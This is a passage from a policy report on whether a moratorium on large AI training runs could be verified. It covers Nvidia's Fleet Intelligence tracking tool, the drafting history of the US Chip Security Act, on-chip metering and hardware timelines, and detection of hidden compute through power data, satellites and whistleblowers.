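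This system could still help enforce a moratorium. Its readings overlap with those that Rahman and Tajdari used to tell training from other work, so a way to collect such data from a large fleet already exists. A verifier would need the GPU to sign the readings, and would need rules against switching the agent off. A Chinese verifier would also object that the data go to an American company.

#### The requirement for neoclouds

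On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. The tool would let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

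This stops the companies it covers from avoiding monitoring in the easiest way, by never installing it. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the affected chips or indicate what would happen to a company that refused. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report of a similar condition, that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

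Buyers seem willing to comply if they get chips in return. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) cites an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, who said the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped win approval for sales. This is the view of one executive with an interest in sales, but the reasoning is sound, because a seller of scarce chips can require monitoring by contract without waiting for new hardware or a new law.

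Coverage is small so far. Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as five H100s, they would make up about 1% of the world's AI computing power. The new requirement also leaves out American cloud companies, which own most of the chips a moratorium would have to cover, and all chips that Nvidia did not design.

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The tool's design supports that assessment.

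### The argument over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible*, 2026).

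Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill, but he is also a former particle physicist who designed computer chips. He had earlier told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

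Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds now makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for Nvidia. The association may have meant that tracking would be difficult for the wider industry, since it represents many chip companies and some of their products may lack the necessary security functions. A mandate also has to work reliably on every covered chip, including difficult cases that an optional tool can leave out. But Newsroom America reports that the bill would accept facility inspections or company attestations instead of pings, so a company that couldn't build a ping system could still comply.

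The demonstrations on H100s are weaker evidence than supporters of the bill suggest. The Heritage Foundation writes that they used the delay-based method, which it says can identify the country a chip is in without hardware changes, but it doesn't name the test or give an error rate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also mentions working prototypes on H100s. Both organisations favour mandatory location checks. The method rests on well-understood physics, and it would be surprising if it failed on a cooperative owner's chip. For a moratorium, the important results are how often it wrongly flags honest sites across a large fleet and how well it works against an owner who has copied a key.

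### Where the years would go

Ansari gives a timeline for on-chip metering from the 2024 CNAS report. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and it would take about 4 more years for the new chips to make up a large enough share of the world's chips. If development began in January 2027, they would reach that share between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

These are policy researchers' estimates, so they could be wrong by years in either direction. They also assume that chip companies make the effort. If a company had started when CNAS published its report, the faster schedule would have produced a finished design by mid-2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering, flexHEGs and hardware off-switches as mechanisms without a working prototype.

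#### Design

Engineers have to turn a rule such as "stop at 10^26 FLOP" into circuits and firmware, then check that ordinary programs still run correctly and that no sequence of instructions gets around the limit. Chip companies work on several generations at once and settle the main features of each long before it goes on sale. A requirement adopted today would therefore probably come too late for the next generation, unless firmware alone could meet it.

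Making the hardware secure would take longer than making it work. Petrie and colleagues, whom Ansari quotes, are confident that some version of a flexHEG is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and have simpler rules. Reaching a high standard of physical security "could take several years", partly because a company has to build enclosures, pay skilled people to break into them and redesign the parts that failed.

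Ansari also notes that published work hasn't established how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down when all the chip's data must pass through it. The estimate in *Technical Options* covers only the slowdown from encryption. Building a prototype would probably be a faster way to find out than further analysis.

#### Fabrication

A finished design goes to a factory such as TSMC's, where each wafer spends months passing through hundreds of steps. Other factories then package and test the chips. If the tests reveal a mistake in the circuits, the designer has to correct the layout and have new wafers made, which adds months. A mistake in firmware is far easier to fix because the designer can issue an update.

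AMD's processors with a protective silicon layer suggest how long such hardware takes to develop. AMD expects to produce them 14 to 19 months after announcing them, even though they are much smaller than an AI chip and AMD had presumably done much of the design before the announcement.

#### Replacement

New chips help only as they displace old ones, and how quickly they do so depends heavily on sales. Suppose every AI chip made from January 2027 had the new mechanism, and the world already had 53 million H100-equivalents without it. After four years, the old chips would make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, but nearly 30% if sales stayed at the 2026 level of roughly 33 million.

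The four-year estimate therefore looks reasonable during a boom, but a moratorium might end the boom. As with unregistered chips, the number of old chips matters more than their share of the total. A hidden training run on 29,000 H100s would need less than 0.1% of those 53 million, so inspectors would have to keep watching the old chips for as long as they worked.

#### Whether there is time

Ansari warns that hardware governance depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration could erode in about the time it takes to develop the mechanisms. A rule that bound Nvidia and TSMC would then cover less and less of the world's computing power. The concern is reasonable, but the concentration may last longer than Ansari implies. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall relative to Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory, though China could find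 another source or make its own.

The taxonomy recommends early investment in on-chip metering, proofs of training, flexHEG records and hardware licensing. Metering seems the best place to start, because licences, training limits and many of the proposed proofs depend on a trustworthy count of what the chip has done.

### What existing chips could gain

Software on the server is the quickest to add. According to Nvidia's guide, the Fleet Intelligence agent works with chips as old as the 2020 Ampere generation. The agent should use under 1% of the server's processor and less than 500 megabytes of memory. An operator could install it across a fleet in days, but the owner can remove it just as quickly.

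A firmware update is harder for the owner to undo. It could add signed replies for location checks, Petrie's usage licences or Shavit's hashed snapshots of weights. It works best on chips that already have a protected private key and secure boot. The H100 has both, since Nvidia fuses keys into it at the factory. An older chip without a protected key could run the new firmware, but the chip's signatures would prove much less.

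Ansari regards adapting the H100's existing performance counters as the cheapest way to add metering, though enforcing a licence's maximum would require some additional logic. This design is also the weakest against a hostile owner, who could access the counters through the firmware.

Ansari describes a RAND proposal that would slow a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired, rather than shut it down completely. At that speed, the 29,000 chips that could normally finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would need about 27 years.

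A firmware update can't change start-up code that the factory made permanent, hide exposed wiring on the circuit board, or make a chip destroy its keys when somebody drills into it. It also can't reach a chip whose owner refuses to install it, as holders of smuggled chips probably would.

Separate devices can supply some of what the chips lack. Inspectors could clamp power probes to the supply cables, put gateways on a building's outside connections, and seal the server cases, all without the chip designer's help. But installing and guarding the equipment at many sites would take a lot of work, and no one has yet built the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

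A guarantee processor in a replacement network card might also work with existing chips. It could control the traffic between servers, but not between the chips inside one server, which have their own fast links. That would probably be enough to restrict a large run, because 29,000 chips occupy about 3,600 eight-chip servers that must exchange data constantly. The cards would need seals, because otherwise the owner could put the old ones back.

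Other functions have to wait for new chip designs, including Petrie's thousands of security blocks, counters that the owner can't alter, and limits on linking chips together that are built into the chip's own connections. A full flexHEG would also need a package designed from the start to combine cooling, fast cables and tamper sensors.

Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements later. This suits the different adversaries in each setting. An American cloud company that already sends its readings to Nvidia could report its FLOP counts fairly soon, and a regulator could audit the company in the usual way. Chinese and American inspectors could not rely on those counts, so they would need their own probes and seals on each other's machines until the enclosed processors were available.

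## Requiring the mechanisms by law

The Chip Security Act is the main US attempt to require location checks on AI chips by law. Its sponsors want to stop chip smuggling. As of 5 December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed it. The original bills of May 2025 would have required every exported AI chip to have a location function. Under the June 2026 version, periodic inspections or a company's certificate could be enough. Neither version covers chips in American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI computing power.

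### The original bills

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House as H.R. 3447, with three Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, including Bill Foster.

Cotton's bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The same rule applied when a chip moved from one foreign country to another or changed hands within one. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical safeguard, as long as it was feasible on the day the bill became law.

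Licensed exporters would have had to report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The Secretary could also have kept a record of each exported chip's location and current user, in effect a registry.

The part most relevant to a moratorium was a study due within a year. The Secretary, working with the Secretary of Defense, would have had to examine "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could include off-switches. The Secretary would then have had two years to require any mechanism that seemed appropriate. Within about three years, this version could therefore have led to compulsory checks on what exported chips were computing.

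### How the text changed

Most of the later changes first appeared in a July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The draft extended the 180-day deadline to a year and added on-site audits and company certificates to the accepted mechanisms. It also stated that nothing in the bill directed the Secretary to require a kill switch.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with similar alternatives in March 2026. On 28 June, Huizenga proposed a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add the Act to the annual defence bill. The table compares this revision with the Senate bill of May 2025.

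| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported AI chips and computers in listed export-control categories | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centres |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Show whether a chip has illegally gone to a country of concern |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any feasible software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | Audits, company certificates, pings, or others that the Secretary finds reliable |
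| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | At the Secretary's discretion |
| Study of further measures | After one year, including workload verification | After two years, with no mention of workload verification |
| Adopting those measures | Secretary must require any found appropriate | Secretary may require them |

#### Chips and mechanisms

The June amendment excludes ordinary processors, network switches and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. This exempts gaming cards, which are poorly suited to training large models. The Secretary would have to keep the definition up to date, so a new product name alone should not exempt an AI chip.

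The choice of mechanisms matters more. A company with American headquarters could periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for. The amendment calls this an attestation, meaning a statement by the company rather than a cryptographic signature from a chip. The company would also have to show that it kept continuous, secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia could probably show this, but a company that only sold servers could not.

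The Secretary could therefore carry out the Act without requiring location verification on any chip. Some supporters still describe the earlier, stricter version. In August 2026 American Compass, a conservative think tank, wrote that the Act would fight smuggling "by requiring location verification technology for advanced AI chips". The bills of May 2025 would require this, but the June amendment would only permit it.

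The June amendment also loosened the standard of proof. The committee's version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The amendment requires it only to the extent that the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress support it, so the Commerce Department would largely set its own standard.

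#### Reports and records

The June amendment made the duty to report optional, but its wording is better for verification in one respect. The 2025 bill required a report only when an exporter had credible information that something was wrong. Under the amendment, the Secretary could require one whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding for long enough could then trigger a report without other evidence of a problem.

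The June amendment retains and expands the Secretary's power to keep a record of chips. In 2025 the Secretary could demand information for the record only from holders of export licences or other authorisations. The amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. Factories that only fabricate chips would not have to add security mechanisms, but the Secretary could apparently still ask them for information.

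#### Timetable

If the President signed the June amendment into law on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until 29 July 2027 to recommend mechanisms to Congress and until 27 September to propose rules. The final rule would be due by the end of 2027, leaving 95 days for public comments and revisions.

The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and the Secretary could require them by the end of 2030. Three more annual studies would follow, and the last could lead to new requirements as late as the end of 2033.

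Those studies would no longer have to consider workload verification, but the Secretary could still examine it under a catch-all clause covering any suitable method of preventing unauthorised use. The studies would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, which would be very useful to the verifier of a moratorium.

### The Act's course through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In *UNANIMOUS*, Rep. Bill Huizenga's office presents the bill as a response to continuing reports of chips being smuggled into China. Chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), that exporters need confidence that advanced chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

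The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mainly for ten extra employees at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It expects companies that don't need an export licence to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information. These figures leave out what licensed exporters would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because budget law does not count conditions on an export licence as a mandate.

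Few standalone bills get time for a vote in both chambers, so sponsors often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Huizenga had already drafted an amendment in the summer of 2025 to attach the Chip Security Act to another House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025).

In July 2026 the Act moved closer to becoming law. Senators added it to the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill that the bill's leaders proposed together, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*Tech*, 2026). The report also said that Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the bill, for reasons unrelated to chips.

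The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). It is not clear whether the bill included Huizenga's amendment. In August, American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to "join your Senate colleagues" and accept the chip measures in the final version, which suggests that the House bill lacked at least some of them. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed one.

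On 3 December Senator Tim Scott signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. The set presumably includes the Chip Security Act. Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, where Cotton's bill had been since May 2025, so his support removes a likely obstacle. There appears to have been no final text or vote by 5 December.

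A similar measure failed at this stage a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its defence bill, but the House did not. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports that Microsoft supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. White House officials pressed lawmakers to leave it out, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Negotiators did so in December, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia.

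The Chip Security Act has better prospects in some ways, because it would restrict smuggling more than lawful sales and no committee member voted against it. But *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the technology industry opposed it and two related bills. Scott's endorsement probably makes the Act more likely to be included, though the final negotiations could still remove or weaken it.

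### Related measures

The White House's opposition is a little surprising, because its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring with industry whether location verification could keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said that the Chip Security Act advances the plan. The Act pursues the same goal, but the plan did not call for a legal requirement.

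The Senate package includes two other bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2, would give Congress a say in chip exports to countries such as China. The Senate's version would ban sales of the most advanced chips to those countries for 18 months. The MATCH Act, approved by 36 votes to 8, would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. That could limit the number of Chinese-made chips, which an American registry would not cover.

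The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act deals more directly with detection. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, it would create a programme at the export-control bureau to reward people who report violations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on the same day as the MATCH Act. It would be the easiest of these bills to adapt to a moratorium, because secret training runs need engineers, electricians and suppliers who could report them, and rewarding those reports would not depend on any new function in a chip.

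### Objections and replies

#### New security holes

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function could make American chips less secure, compromising the systems they power and putting allied countries that rely on the chips at risk.

Huizenga replied in March that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. Its wording has changed in response to this sort of concern. Under the June amendment, the bill does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and every study of stronger mechanisms must consider whether they would introduce new weaknesses. If the Secretary accepted audits, a company that distrusted new firmware could choose them instead. The objection is therefore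 weaker than it was in 2025, but it still applies to chips that have to answer pings.

#### Lost sales

Foreign customers might avoid a chip that reports to an American agency, especially if they could buy a Chinese one that doesn't. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urges Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

Supporters argue that location checks could increase lawful sales. The 2025 bills suggested that better security would let the United States loosen its export controls and send partners "streamlined and larger shipments". The June amendment asks the Secretary to recommend where controls could be relaxed for chips with security mechanisms. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, stresses instead that existing export controls would work better.

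The supporters' argument is fairly convincing while chips are scarce, but it would weaken if Huawei could supply comparable chips in large numbers. The amendment addresses this possibility with an annual assessment of foreign competitors and a waiver. The Secretary could suspend the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export-control powers had not dealt with the foreign competition. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

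#### Predictable inspections

Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment away or borrow servers to fill the gaps. The point is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

The Secretary could require surprise visits in the regulations, since an audit that a smuggler could easily prepare for would hardly count as "reliable verification". Requiring them in the law itself would still be safer, because a future Secretary under pressure from industry could otherwise settle for a yearly visit scheduled in advance.

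Company certificates have a similar weakness. Requiring a company to control its chips continuously is a useful safeguard, but a company headquartered in the United States may still be dishonest, as the charges against a co-founder of Super Micro suggest. The Secretary could compare certificates with sales records and inspect a random sample of sites.

Ten extra employees would be too few for this work. If the system covered 5 million exported chips and one in a thousand raised a false alarm each week, each employee would have to handle 500 alarms a week, on top of writing regulations and processing licences. Exporters would have to do most of the checking, and the bureau would need more inspectors to monitor them.

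#### Slow deadlines

Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long, given how quickly AI is advancing, and suspects that industry pressure extended them. If 28% of new computing power keeps going outside the United States and sales stay at the 2026 level, about 9 million H100-equivalents will reach other countries during the year before the rule applies. Some of those will be Chinese-made chips, which the rule would not cover.

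The Secretary could act sooner, as Rehman acknowledges, because the deadlines are only upper limits. A year is also not very long for writing rules that many companies and countries must follow. It is too short for new hardware, so the first requirements would have to rely on inspections, certificates, and software or firmware updates. The longer wait for stronger mechanisms is harder to justify, because the Secretary could begin studying them on the first day.

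### The backdoor dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China, and the US government had agreed weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

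Nvidia denied the allegation. In its public statement a few days later, Reber distinguished backdoors and kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. Nvidia's later monitoring service fits that description where customers can choose whether to install it, but less well where Nvidia requires it of foreign cloud companies.

The regulator acted before Congress had passed anything, so the proposal alone was enough to cast doubt on an American product. The regulator may have had other motives, such as encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, but the episode still supports the industry's fear of losing sales.

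It also shows how little an assurance in American law can achieve. The clause on kill switches was already in the draft of 15 July 2025, two weeks before the summons, but a Chinese buyer has no reason to rely on it, because Congress could repeal it and a secret backdoor would not need a law.

Beijing's objections have since broadened. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes Liu Chang of the Chinese embassy in Washington, who told the United States to "stop politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. He was responding to all three bills in the Senate package, two of which would restrict sales to China much more directly than location checks.

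This could complicate a moratorium, because China would have to accept mechanisms that it first encountered as American tools against Chinese buyers. A treaty could make them more acceptable by applying the same checks to American data centres and giving Chinese inspectors access to the results, neither of which the Chip Security Act provides for.

### What the Act leaves out of a moratorium

The June amendment would help a moratorium somewhat by starting an official record of exported chips and giving companies practice in accounting for them. But its purpose is different, and the table shows how much a moratorium statute would have to add.

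| Subject | June 2026 amendment | What a moratorium statute would need |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Moving a chip illegally to a country of concern | Training above a stated limit, with rules for counting computation |
| Chips covered | Exported chips | Chips in the United States and those already sold abroad as well |
| Records | Location and current user | Cloud customers and logs of large workloads |
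| Inspections | Periodic audits abroad, as one option | Unannounced visits at home, including by a treaty partner's inspectors |
| Power to stop a chip | No instruction to require it | Power to order a run to stop, and a decision on usage licences |
| Waiver | Partly for competitiveness | Only under agreed conditions, such as another party's breach |

#### Chips at home and already abroad

The June amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and about 72% of them are in the country, the Act would leave out about 36 million, enough for more than 1,200 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

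The Act would cover some chips already abroad, because its requirement applies when a chip moves to another country or changes owners. A chip that stayed with the same owner in the same place would not need a security mechanism, though the Secretary could still check its location. The requirement would not cover chips designed and made in China. A moratorium statute could require every American owner to register existing chips by a fixed date, but doing the same in China would take an agreement.

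#### Location and training

A mechanism would satisfy the Act if it reliably showed that a chip had not illegally gone to a country of concern. The owner could still use the chip for any lawful computation, including a training run of any size. The Secretary must also consider in the first report whether anyone has illegally *accessed* a chip, which might include remote rental, but the requirement that follows refers only to diversion.

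A moratorium statute would first have to prohibit training above a limit, such as 10^26 FLOP. It would need a rule for adding up computation across companies, sites and successive versions of a model, including the computation used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. An official would need the power to lower the limit as training methods improved. The 2023 executive order, since withdrawn, is only a partial precedent because it required reports but did not limit training.

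Owners would then have to keep evidence of what their chips did. The statute could require training transcripts, signed readings from the chips and records of cloud customers, and let inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work. As a modest first step, Congress could restore the 2025 bill's study of workload verification without deciding whether it wanted a moratorium.

#### Kill switches

Under the clause on kill switches, nothing in the Act may be read as *directing* the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The same applies to location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. But the clause does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring any of these, and the amendment preserves the Secretary's other powers under export-control law. Lawyers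 could argue about whether those powers were enough to require a kill switch.

In practice, though, the clause would discourage any Secretary from trying. Usage licences, limits on linking chips and flexHEG caps on training all work by hindering a chip under certain conditions. A moratorium that relied on them would need explicit authority from Congress and rules on who held the keys.

Instead of requiring these mechanisms, the statute could let a regulator order a company to stop a training run and ask a court to enforce the order. For a domestic company with known data centres, this would probably be enough, and it would avoid the dispute over remote control. The process would have to be fast enough to stop the run before it finished.

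#### Inspections, penalties and exceptions

Inspectors, some of whom might be Chinese, would need a legal right to enter private American data centres. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets international inspectors visit American companies and provides for warrants when an owner refuses. A moratorium statute could copy that arrangement, with strict time limits so that an owner couldn't use a court case to delay an inspection until a training run was finished.

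A breach of the Chip Security Act would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. Such penalties would probably deter most executives at large American companies. A moratorium statute would need its own penalties, because a forbidden training run inside the United States doesn't involve an export. The statute would also have to apply to government agencies, or at least explain how to check them, since a treaty partner would worry about secret military projects as much as commercial ones.

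The Chip Security Act's waiver would be especially unsuitable for a moratorium. The waiver is based partly on competitiveness, and a moratorium deliberately holds companies back from competing, so grounds for a waiver would exist almost from the start. A better clause would suspend the American limit only after a specified finding that another party had broken the agreement, and would require notice to the remaining parties. The statute might also take effect only once China had adopted matching duties. This would address the fear that the United States would stop alone, but it would let either government delay the moratorium indefinitely.

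## Judging whether a moratorium could be verified

A government could probably verify a ban on the largest training runs by its own companies with methods that exist now. Verifying the same ban between the United States and China would need inspectors inside each other's data centres, and would be least able to detect training on chips that nobody has found. A lower compute limit would be much harder to verify, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs tens of megawatts of power, while the equipment for a run of 10^24 FLOP would fit inside an ordinary factory.

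### The test

A verifier has to notice a forbidden training run early enough for somebody to stop it, whether the evidence is a broken seal or something else. The verifier must also raise few enough false alarms that governments take each one seriously.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies a second deadline, which applies to the party that complies. In its model, a leader and a follower both pause, the follower secretly resumes, and the leader must detect this and respond before the follower catches up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause even if nobody cheats, so the later the follower resumes, the faster it can close the same gap. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. A leader that needed ten months to detect and respond would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. The figures depend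 on the model's assumptions, but a long pause probably needs either faster verification or a cap on chip production.

False alarms matter because inspections are limited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would allow each country to receive at most 20 "challenge inspections" a year, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Suppose a detector has a 95% chance of flagging a hidden data centre but also flags 199 innocent sites a year. If inspectors picked 20 of the 200 flagged sites at random, their chance of visiting the hidden data centre that year would be only 9.5%.

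### Combining the checks

Suppose a registry covers 90% of a country's chips, 90% of those report honestly, and a detector recognises 95% of forbidden training. It is tempting to multiply:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

This is the chance of catching a violator who picks chips at random. A real violator would pick the chips that nobody is watching. In a country with a million chips, 100,000 would be outside the registry, more than three times the 29,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. On those chips, the registry and the detector have no chance of catching anything. The figure that matters is therefore a minimum:

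strength of verification = lowest chance of timely detection on any route that can support the run

Improving the detector from 95% to 99% would not change this figure. Finding half of the unregistered chips would not help much either, since the remaining 50,000 would still be enough.

Using several checks against the same method of evasion makes detection more likely. If satellites have a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, informants 40% and power records 50%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 79%. This assumes that the checks fail independently, but a government could weaken all three at once by putting the site in a mine with its own generator and hand-picked staff.

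*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight existing proposals and finds that they focus more on keeping known chips within the rules than on controlling new chips or finding hidden ones. It also predicts that finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become unmanageable as forbidden training runs get smaller.

### Checks that do not rely on chips

#### Electricity

A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined whether the United States could find clusters this small, since a violator might link hundreds of them into one training run. It could almost always find a cluster that has its own electricity meter, because the cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when they are closed. Among 796 measured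 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six averaged more than 90% of their peak load in a typical month.

Utilities have already found loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power leaving its substations with its customers' meter readings to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 such sites existed at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually cut annual theft by over 80%.

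A more careful violator would hide the cluster behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the cluster does. Inspectors would have to visit a sample of the businesses that could be hiding one. Parshall finds that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make, roughly 30,000 a year. A government could manage that on its own territory, but it would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors do it. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own power, and a government that was itself cheating could falsify the meter data.

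#### Satellites and hiding places

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The most distinctive feature is the cooling equipment. Below that size, a data centre starts to look like any other commercial building.

Violators could also try to hide data centers under the sea or in mines. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible, but that the constant repairs would be extremely difficult. Maintenance would be much easier in a mine. It would be easier still in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract no attention, so intelligence agencies should probably worry more about these buildings than about underwater sites.

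#### People

Inspectors can interview people who might know of a violation, and some may come forward unasked. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology but depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. The paper on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, lists 199 authors. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. It would fall to 18% with only 20 people, or with 200 people who were each a tenth as likely to report.

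A government that secretly broke the moratorium would choose loyal people, and could tell most of them that the work was lawful. The MIRI draft tries to make reporting more likely by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum and by cancelling any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from coming forward.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but persuading others is difficult because an agency may not want to reveal its sources or methods. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors have nevertheless used intelligence from member states, including in the cases of Iran and North Korea.

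#### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with technical ones in six layers. The first uses security features inside the chips. The next two use separate devices, one to intercept the data passing between chips and one to measure physical signals such as power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images and public information supplement them. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to expose a violation on its own. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance of doing so, a violator would escape less than 2% of the time.

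The layers offer less protection against a hidden site. Nobody has attached monitoring devices there, and the owner won't volunteer the chips' logs, so only the three layers that depend on people remain. If each had a 50% chance of catching the violator, together they would catch it 88% of the time if they were independent, but only 50% of the time if they always succeeded or failed together. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, since a violator who chose staff carefully would weaken all three.

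Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that violators could probably get around the chip and device layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart similarly think countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. Most of the technical methods need years of work, but physical access can often substitute for them. If a treaty kept inspectors out of data centres, verification would have to wait until those methods were ready.

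### MIRI's draft agreement

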